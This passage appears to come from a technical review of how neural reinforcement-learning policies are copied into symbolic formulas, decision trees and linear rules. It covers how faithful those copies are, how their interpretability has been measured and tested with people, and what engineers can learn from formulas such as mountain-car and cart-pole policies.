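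FIPE extracts rules such as decision trees. *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) made fidelity an aim for formulas. Its method, SPID, collects data with GM-DAGGER, a variant of DAgger named for the geometric mean in its loss function, and then fits equations by symbolic regression. A geometric mean multiplies its terms and takes a root, so halving a small term lowers it as much as halving a large one, whereas an ordinary average responds mainly to the largest terms.

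Li and colleagues tested SPID in six environments, on networks trained with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms, and report that it preserved performance and fidelity better than the alternatives. They also use the equations to study how policies change during training. This requires fidelity, because a formula that leaves out a network's faults would hide when in training they appeared.

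### Copies tested on random inputs

One way to address Rudin's point about inputs is to test the copy on inputs that vary independently, so that no variable can stand in for another. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* does this with simulated grazing creatures, each controlled by a small network. The network's eleven inputs describe the nearby grass, the neighbouring creatures, and the creature's own energy and age. At each step, the network chooses one of four directions or stays put. The experimenters ran 243 networks on 1,024 random inputs each, then used half the results to find a formula and the other half to test it. Accuracy was the share of test inputs on which the formula chose the network's action.

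They compared two ways of finding the formula:

- A genetic algorithm evolved a population of 384 formulas separately for each network, with time limits from 5 seconds to 45 minutes.
- A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, read 64 of the recorded inputs and actions and wrote a formula symbol by symbol. It took 0.63 seconds on average, or 4.08 seconds when it kept five candidate formulas open at once.

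The transformer had a higher average accuracy than the genetic algorithm at every time limit, even 45 minutes. It had been trained beforehand on 450,100 random formulas and the actions they produce, but not on any real creature's network. The training took about 28 hours, as long as 37 of the 45-minute searches, so the transformer saves time only for someone with many networks to copy. It also works only for the inputs and operators it was trained on, whereas a genetic algorithm can start on a new task straight away.

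The formula described earlier, which compares three amounts of grass with the creature's age, matched the network in 509 of 512 test cases, or 99.4 per cent. In the other three, the network went right and the formula went left or ahead. Because the inputs varied independently, this is good evidence that the network largely ignores the seven inputs missing from the formula, including the creature's energy, the other creatures and the grass in the fourth direction.

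The random inputs often signal neighbours on all four sides at once, which a creature in a meadow would rarely meet, so accuracy may differ in the situations it usually faces. Copying may also have been easier because the experimenters kept only creatures that had made at least 75 per cent of their moves towards the largest gain in energy. A formula can easily express this habit by picking the largest of several amounts.

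It is also unclear how well the formulas would keep a creature alive, because they never controlled one directly. Creatures only used them to retrain their own networks or to teach others. In a small world with only one formula available, "go where there is most grass", the creatures tended to live longer. This effect disappeared in a larger world with the full range of formulas.

### When a small error hides a poor copy

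Formulas copied from a trading network show how hard it is to judge a formula's fidelity from its average error. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks to protect the owner of a call option on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. The option loses value when the index falls, so the owner offsets the loss by selling some of the index short. Each day the network chooses how much to sell, as a hedge ratio between 0 and 1. The standard ratio comes from the Black–Scholes option-pricing formula. Zernikov penalised the networks for daily losses, and they learned to sell slightly less than the formula gives.

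He then used symbolic regression to find a correction to the Black–Scholes ratio. For 2016, it was

correction = σ(e^m − 2.949)

where m compares the expected price of the index with the price fixed in the option, and σ is the volatility implied by option prices. If m is 1 and σ is 0.2, the correction is −0.046, so a Black–Scholes ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.454.

Over nine test years, the formulas' ratios had an average correlation of 0.995 with the networks' ratios and an average error of 0.021. The high correlation is weak evidence that the formulas copy the networks well, because most of each ratio comes from Black–Scholes, which the formula is given. The networks' ratios were on average only 0.031 below the Black–Scholes ratios, so the error is about two thirds of the average correction that the formula was meant to capture. The correlation between the formula's correction and the network's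 correction would be a better test.

The formulas nevertheless traded well. On average, they improved the reward over Black–Scholes by 1.131, compared with 0.528 for the networks. Closer copies did not do better. The 2022 formula had the smallest error of all, 0.012, and was the only one to earn significantly less reward than its network. The 2017 formula, simply m − 1.045, had the largest error, 0.036, and earned more than its network. Zernikov also tried different rules for choosing among the formulas, always on data from before the test year:

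| Rule for choosing the formula | Average complexity | Average error | Reward compared with Black–Scholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest formula with nearly the best fit | 9.6 | 0.021 | +1.131 |
| Best fit | 16.6 | 0.020 | +1.131 |
| Highest reward | 7.2 | 0.027 | +1.133 |
| Smallest losses in the worst cases | 11.1 | 0.023 | +0.954 |
| Least variation on the downside | 5.9 | 0.028 | +1.022 |

The best-fitting formulas were over twice as long as those chosen for reward, and earned no more reward. Small differences in action can still matter. When Zernikov smoothed the networks' ratios, changing them by only 0.006 on average, the reward rose significantly in three of the nine years.

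The formulas sold less of the index, as the networks did, and had the same weaknesses. Both earned significantly less reward than Black–Scholes in 2022, when the index fell by about 20 per cent, and had more variable results in 2023. The formulas lost some of the networks' finer adjustments to market conditions. They also left out one of the networks' four inputs, the amount already sold, which should matter little here because trading was free in the experiment. Zernikov used the formulas to trade in place of the networks, so a trader who uses one needs to understand only the formula. But its failures in 2022 and 2023 would have been hard to foresee from the expression alone.

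Bunch, Ergür and colleagues had less success in *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026). Computers often solve a system of polynomial equations by first rewriting it as a *Gröbner basis*, an equivalent system that is easier to solve. How long this takes depends on how the program ranks the terms of the equations. Bunch and colleagues trained networks to set the ranking by giving each variable a weight. On over 100 artificial systems, the networks beat the most common standard ranking about 95 per cent of the time. Symbolic regression then produced a formula for each of the three weights, and these formulas did better than the standard ranking on some systems and worse on others.

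The formula for the first weight had a mean squared error of 0.00056, compared with 0.00084 for a constant of 0.335. The constant does nearly as well because the networks' weights hardly vary. The formula's R² is therefore about 0.33, meaning it explains only about a third of the variation. Small differences also matter in this task. In a computer-vision problem from the same study, one network produced the weights 0.326, 0.352 and 0.322. The formula's typical error, about 0.024, would be enough to change which variable ranks first or last.

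Bunch and colleagues take the failure as evidence that the networks use geometric structure too complex for a simple formula. The search may also have found patterns that exist only by accident. That could easily happen because it had over 50 inputs to choose from and not many more than 100 systems to learn from, and two of the three formulas have 37 and 40 parts. Copying networks for many more systems would help to separate the two explanations.

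Bunch and colleagues still found that the formulas and some decision trees relied on only a few of the exponents in the equations. They suggest that a program could choose a ranking using only those exponents. This is worth trying, but the finding is weak evidence of which inputs the networks use, because a formula or tree that copies a network poorly may rely on different inputs.

### Copying part of a network

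A short formula may be able to replace part of a network even when the whole network is too complex for one. Tan and colleagues used SymTorch to replace parts of networks with formulas, mostly outside control. In one experiment, they trained networks to predict the motion of particles. One part of each network computed the force between two particles, and symbolic regression recovered the correct law for all four kinds of force they tried, including spring and electric forces. Searching for a formula directly in the raw data had not worked, because the formula would have had to describe both the force and its combined effect on a hundred particles.

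In another experiment, a network learned the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solutions are chaotic, from a single path. The network predicted that path better than the formulas that replaced its central part, but the formulas had much lower errors than the network on 200 new paths. Tan and colleagues think the network had learned piecemeal rules that fitted only the first path. The formulas lost those rules, which improved their predictions on new paths but made them less faithful to the network. Someone using the formulas to audit the network would therefore have missed its main weakness.

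The largest network Tan and colleagues modified was a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block that processes every word separately, and they replaced some of these blocks with formulas. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Replacing one block raised perplexity by 0.444, made the model 2.4 per cent faster and saved 158 megabytes of memory. Replacing four made it 9.8 per cent faster but raised perplexity by up to 3 points. Most of this loss came from compressing each block's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8, which they did to make the search for formulas possible. Compression alone did about as much damage as compression and formulas together.

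When no short formula fits everywhere, another option is to fit one only near a single input. SymTorch includes a method for this called SLIME. On eight datasets, its formulas matched the network near the chosen points more closely than the linear models fitted by LIME, a popular method. For a control policy, a formula like this could explain a single action, such as why a car braked at a given moment.

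A faithful formula also has to reproduce the network's mistakes, and these are hard to tell apart from mistakes in the fit. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model to multiply three-digit numbers and searched for a formula for its answers. The program selected

x₁ × (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

which is the correct product plus an odd extra term. They interpret such terms as systematic errors of the model. But the sine of a whole number jumps about almost at random from one number to the next, so a term like this can also fit a few wrong answers by chance. The plain product x₀x₁ was on the Pareto front too. Comparing both formulas with the model's answers to new multiplications would show which is the better copy.

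## Up to 2026: whether people can read the formulas more easily

No study appears to have directly tested whether people understand an evolved policy better than the network it came from. Claims that the formulas are easier to read rest on weaker evidence. Most papers count the parts of a formula. Kohler and colleagues measured how long a computer takes to run a policy and how much space its code takes up. A few researchers have tested people, but they used either formulas that don't control anything or policies in some other form.

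### What a node count leaves out

These two formulas have seven nodes each:

- 3θ + ω + x
- sin(cos(θ/(ω + x)))

In the first formula, every variable has its own term. If the pole leans another 0.1 radians, the output rises by 0.3, whatever the other variables are. In the second formula, the effect of the same lean depends on ω and x, and on where the cosine and sine are in their cycles. To find out whether the output rises or falls, a reader has to work out the whole expression, and the answer holds only for those values of the variables.

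The second formula also contains a division, which GP programs usually redefine. The program that Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues used in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* replaces a/b with

sign(b) × a/(|b| + 0.000001)

If b is exactly zero, its sign is 0 by the usual convention, and so is the result. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.000001, the result is 50,000. In Shimooka and Fujimoto's program, a division by zero gave 1. The same printed term, such as θ/ω, can therefore mean different things in different programs, and the difference matters because ω passes through zero whenever the pole changes direction. Virgolin and colleagues' program also takes the absolute value before it computes a logarithm, so the logarithm of −2 equals that of 2, but the printed formula doesn't show this step.

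Differences in units can also mislead readers about which variable matters more. In 3θ + x, the angle θ has the larger coefficient. But in Gymnasium's cart-pole, the angle stays within about 0.21 radians, so 3θ never exceeds 0.63, while the cart's position x can reach 2.4 units from the centre. Ranking the variables by their coefficients therefore gives the wrong order. Hein avoided this by rescaling every variable to the same spread, but readers then have to convert each number back to interpret it physically. The tree heights and leaf depths that Zhang and colleagues compared don't capture any of these differences either.

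### Running time and code size as stand-ins for readers

Testing people is expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two measurements that a computer can make instead, one for each of Lipton's two senses of simulatability. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the size of its code in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

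They took trained networks from a public collection for 16 tasks: eight classic control tasks, four simulated robots and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the policies received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. They then copied the networks into linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. An oblique tree can test a combination of variables at each branch, such as the difference between two positions. Counting different sizes separately, there were 15 kinds of policy and about 40,000 copies, 35,000 of them for the classic control tasks. None of the copies was an evolved formula. The linear policies come closest, since they are formulas whose form is fixed in advance.

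The comparison works only if all the policies run in the same kind of code. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues timed decision trees with 64 tests. The trees took 79 microseconds per action as ordinary Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard software library, so most of the library's running time had nothing to do with the policy. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation after another. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of size.

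With the rewritten code, the ranking of policy types by interpretability depended on the measure. Trees were more interpretable than networks by running time, because a tree carries out only the tests along one path. By code size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type had the best combination of interpretability and return on every task by either measure. A network had the best combination on the lunar lander, and a tree had it on Pong.

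Simpler policies did not always perform worse. On the lunar lander, policies could be simplified to a certain point without lowering the return, and on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. No copy solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict a good policy's running time from the properties of its task. The number of state variables accounted for 81 per cent of the total importance of these properties in the model.

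DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both classic control and the robots, averaged over tasks and types of policy. VIPER's weighted version of DAgger did best on the Atari games. The copies almost always matched their networks on classic control, but on average they did worse than the networks on the robots and the games.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long a computer takes to prove something about a policy. For example, an engineer might ask whether a policy ever pushes a lunar lander downwards when it is near the ground. A program called a solver either finds a state where this happens or proves that none exists. They generated 500 random questions of this kind for each task, and recorded the time whenever the solver proved that no such state exists. They tested only neural networks, because trees need a different solver and the times would not be comparable. The proofs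 took much longer for networks that ran more slowly or had longer code. Small networks were therefore easier to check than large ones, but the test does not show how formulas would compare.

Kohler and colleagues consider their measures validated because they lead to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Running time agrees with those studies. Code size sometimes disagrees, and in those cases they cite Lipton's remark that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree. Since they accept both views, either ranking would have counted as agreement. Running time is also a poor guide to how hard a formula is to work out in one's head, because a processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.0173 as quickly as 2 by 3 and needs little longer for a sine.

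### One linear policy, read closely

A reader can follow the code of Kohler and colleagues' mountain-car policy without understanding the policy. It uses three linear scores, and a calculator is enough to find the action for any one state, but the coefficients are misleading. Velocity has a coefficient of 22.592 in the score for coasting and only 8.237 in the score for accelerating right, which suggests that a car rolling right should normally coast.

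It normally doesn't, because only the differences between the scores matter. Subtracting the score for accelerating left from the score for accelerating right gives

−1.732 × position + 39.067 × velocity − 0.521

The policy prefers right to left when this is positive, which means when

velocity > 0.0133 + 0.0443 × position

At position −0.3 the right-hand side is zero, so the rule pushes the car the way it is already moving, much like force = velocity. Elsewhere the policy turns the car round a little early. At −0.5 the threshold is −0.009, so a car still rolling slowly left already gets a push to the right. At 0.2 the threshold is 0.022, so a car creeping up the right-hand slope gets a push back to the left.

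The same subtraction for coasting and accelerating right shows that the policy coasts only if the velocity is above 0.0477 − 0.0389 × position. At position 0, this threshold is about 0.048. A car that passes this point at 0.05 can reach the flag without the engine, so coasting there does little harm.

A reader can also use the inequality to prove, in one line and without a solver, how the policy behaves in infinitely many states. For example, the threshold is never higher than 0.0133 to the left of position 0, so the policy never accelerates left there while the car is rolling right faster than 0.0133.

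The inequality also reveals a fault in the policy. At position 0.4, just before the flag at 0.5, the threshold is 0.031. If the car gets there with a velocity of 0.01, it could still climb to the flag, because gravity reduces its velocity by 0.0009 per step and the engine can add 0.001. But 0.01 is below the threshold, so the policy accelerates left and sends the car back into the valley. If the car rarely arrives so slowly, the average return would hardly show the problem.

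As printed, the policy has nine numbers and little apparent meaning, but after the subtraction, the rule for choosing between left and right has only two numbers and a clear meaning. Counting the parts of the original code would not predict this. A GP program that evolves one score per action would also miss the simpler rule if it simplifies each score separately, because the simplification that matters here comes from subtracting one score from another.

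### What people can work out from a formula

Virgolin and colleagues tested people directly, with an online survey about 1,000 randomly generated formulas. The formulas had up to four variables and used arithmetic, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. The researchers sent the survey to students and staff at their institutes and posted it on Twitter and a mathematics forum on Reddit. In about 35 days they received 334 responses to eight multiple-choice questions each, a total of 2,672 answers.

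Four of the eight questions tested simulatability. For example, people saw the formula

(5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14)

with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, and had to choose between −410, −41, 410 and −20.5. The top is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. In other questions they had to match a formula to its graph.

The remaining four questions tested decomposability through how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One was whether 5√(sin(x − 3.14)) is bounded and always defined for x between −1 and 1. It is bounded, but it is undefined for positive x because the sine is negative there and has no real square root.

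People also rated their confidence in each answer. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same structure, multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, and fitted a linear model to the results. The model's estimate of interpretability starts at 79.1 per cent and falls by a set of penalties, which Custode and Iacca reused in their complexity measure. The largest penalty is for applying one function directly to the result of another, such as the sine of a cosine.

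The model gives 3θ + ω + x a score of 76.2 and sin(cos(θ/(ω + x))) a score of 64.4, although both have seven nodes. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds two nodes and an operation. Nesting one function inside another lowers the score by as much as five such additions, on top of the penalty for the functions themselves. People's answers therefore confirm that a plain node count misses much of the difficulty. The weighted count of Hein and colleagues also misses the effect of nesting, because it gives a function the same weight whether or not it sits inside another one.

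The model is rough, because it is based on 73 groups of formulas and explains only about half of the variation between them. It also combines the two kinds of question, though a formula can be hard for one and easy for the other. Few people could work out tanh(tanh θ) for θ = 0.3 in their heads, but anyone who knows the shape of tanh can see that the result rises with θ and has the same sign.

The variables in the survey also had no physical meaning, so respondents could not use what they knew about poles or cars. This may have made the formulas harder to read than control policies of the same form. But people who answer a survey about formulas for fun are probably better at reading them than most.

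Virgolin and colleagues then used the model inside GP. One version of the program searched for formulas with low error and high predicted interpretability, and the other for formulas with low error and few nodes. On most of the datasets, the most accurate formulas from the first version had lower error on new data than those from the second. They were often slightly longer, but contained fewer sines, exponentials and logarithms. Virgolin and colleagues describe them as "arguably more interpretable", but did not run a second survey to test whether people could read them more easily.

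### Tests with policies that are not formulas

Studies that test people on control policies mostly use trees or rules. One reason is that researchers rarely copy networks into equations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 17 works that copy a policy into a decision tree but only two that copy one into an equation, one by Kubalík and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. It lists four more that learn an equation directly.

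Kohler and colleagues cite user studies by Freitas, Martens and others as evidence against equations, but those studies are about classification, such as predicting what a protein does. Each prediction in classification is independent of the others, so the result may not carry over to control. The inequality for the mountain car is a sloping line on a graph of velocity against position. An ordinary decision tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and each step requires more tests.

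In 2024, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 AI experts which of four kinds of policy, including polynomial equations, was the most interpretable. The experts favored Kohler and colleagues' own method, which turns oblique trees into Python programs. The survey measured only opinion, because it didn't ask the experts to predict a policy's actions. Kohler and colleagues argue that a test such as "player's position minus ball's position" is easy to understand because it is a distance. In 2025, however, they cited the older user studies as evidence that oblique trees are harder to understand than ordinary ones. Both claims may be right, because an oblique test can also combine quantities whose difference has no meaning, such as a position and a velocity.

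*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) reports what it calls a minimal experiment, in which people predicted a self-driving car's actions. Participants saw the car's view and logical rules extracted from its network, then guessed which of two steering angles it would choose or answered that they were not sure. People who found the rules helpful also tended to guess correctly.

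Two later studies used the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended SILVER, a method for copying networks into simple models. SILVER computes a Shapley value for each input, which is the average change in the policy's output when that input becomes known, over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. It then uses these values to find states on the border between two actions. Qian and Zhao had the original network choose an action in each border state, and fitted trees and linear formulas to those choices. The game has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so they fitted each model to 36 states, one per pair. The inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had computed from the screen.

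Qian and Zhao gave thirty people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree and four game states, and asked them to work out which action the tree would choose. They recorded the participants' answers, response times and trust in the tree. They tested only the tree because it had the clearest rules and outperformed the network it had copied. They report in their abstract that the method substantially improves human understanding, but no participant worked with the network or a formula, so the study had no comparison for the tree. Their discussion of the results covers returns and fidelity but does not give the share of correct answers.

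Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted the copies to all the states that the network had visited, and ran the study with 50 people. They present the answers, times and trust ratings as charts, without stating an overall accuracy. There is also a problem with the questions. The tree they describe for this game first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. These fit the tree from the earlier study, which has this path:

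1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283?
2. If so, is feature 4 at most 2,304.729?
3. If so, is feature 2 at most 6,694.608?
4. If so, choose action 7.

In the second question, the three features are 6,892.513, 765.015 and 6,187.522, so the answer is action 7. A participant can find it with three comparisons, without knowing what any feature measures or that the numbers come from a game. A correct answer shows that someone can follow the tree for one state, but it is little evidence that they understand how the network plays. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning.

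They also print formulas for the lunar lander, whose inputs are physical quantities. These look much more readable, but readers can still misinterpret them. One linear formula outputs the number of an action, where 2 is the main engine and 3 is the right-hand engine. The term for vertical speed is −2.69 × v, with v negative while the lander falls, so a faster fall gives a higher number. In their example, the lander falls at 0.17 and the formula gives 2.02, which rounds to the main engine. If the lander falls at 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 2.91, which rounds to the right-hand engine. A reader could therefore wrongly conclude from the first case that the policy responds to a fast fall by braking. Qian and colleagues found that such a policy crashes, whereas formulas with a separate score for each action kept 99 per cent of the same network's return.

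### What a fair test would measure

People can obviously compute 3θ + ω faster than the output of a network with 171 parameters. It is less clear whether reading a formula helps them predict the controller's behavior better than, for example, watching the network run for a few minutes.

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees with text as explanations of a policy, and its scoring method would suit a test of how easily people read formulas. People predict four actions in each of two phases and rate their confidence in each prediction from 0.2 to 1. A correct prediction adds the confidence to the phase's total, and a wrong one subtracts it. The score is the second total minus the first. Someone who gets two of four right at a confidence of 0.6, then all four right at 0.8, has totals of 0 and 3.2 and so scores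 3.2.

If people see the formula only after the first phase, the subtraction removes what they could have guessed without it. This matters because most people who have pushed a child on a swing would guess what a mountain-car policy does. Kohler and colleagues similarly suspect that when a language model explains polynomial policies, the explanations come from information the model already had about the task, not from the polynomials. An engineer who recognises a PD controller in an evolved formula may also rely partly on what such controllers usually look like.

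### What an engineer can do with a formula

Even without such tests, there are things that an engineer can get from a formula and would struggle to get from a network. A good example is the pendulum policy that Guo and colleagues trained:

torque = −(4.27s₁ + 0.62)(1.9s₂ + 0.42s₃)

In the usual version of this task, s₁ and s₂ are the cosine and sine of the angle from upright, and s₃ is the angular velocity. The first bracket is positive when the pendulum is within about 98 degrees of upright. In that range, the torque opposes both the lean and the motion, as in a PD controller, and the pendulum settles at the top. Further down, the bracket is negative and the velocity term pushes in the direction of the swing, so the pendulum rises higher each time. The policy therefore switches from swinging up to balancing when the bracket changes sign. A network might follow the same rule, but a reader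 couldn't find the 98-degree threshold by looking at its weights.

Checking signs and constants can also expose errors. Qian and colleagues print three linear cart-pole policies, copied from networks that different algorithms had trained. All the coefficients are positive, so the policies respond to each variable in the same direction. The constants are 0.594, 0.508 and −0.498. If the policy rounds the result to 0 for left or 1 for right, as in their other examples, it pushes right from 0.5 upwards. With the cart at rest in the centre and the pole still, the first two policies switch from left to right when the pole is within 1.5 degrees of upright. The third, which is

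−0.498 + 0.841x + 3.58v + 6.71θ + 4.48ω

pushes left until the pole leans 8.5 degrees to the right. Either the minus sign in front of 0.498 is a misprint or the policy has a serious fault, and an engineer would want to know which before using it.

Software can compute how a network's output responds to each input, but only for one state at a time. With a formula, an engineer can often see the response for all states. The same is true of stability. For small angles and a pole that stands on a cart, the angular acceleration is roughly aθ − bF, where F is the force on the cart and a and b are positive constants that depend on the machine. If the policy is F = kθ + dω, the acceleration becomes

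(a − bk)θ − bdω

The pole returns to upright after a small disturbance if k is greater than a/b and d is positive. An engineer can therefore see how far k could drop, for instance because of a weaker motor, before the pole falls. For a network, the engineer can compute the slopes at the upright position and apply the same test, but would have to repeat this after every change to the weights. The test covers only small disturbances and does not account for where the cart ends up.

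The other practical benefit is that people can edit the policy by hand, though the evidence for this comes from trees. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues reported that experts could edit their tree programs to correct unwanted behaviour in Atari games. Changing one branch of a tree affects only the states that reach that branch, whereas changing a coefficient in a formula affects the policy everywhere. In the mountain-car policy, for example, reducing the influence of position would shrink the fault near the flag but also change when the car turns round on the left slope. It would not remove the fault, because even with no position term the threshold is 0.0133, so a car that arrives at a speed of 0.01 is still pushed left. It would be safer to add a rule that accelerates the car right whenever its position is above 0.4, because the engine is stronger than gravity there and the push always helps.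 The engineer would still have to test the edited policy, which would no longer be a faithful copy of the network.
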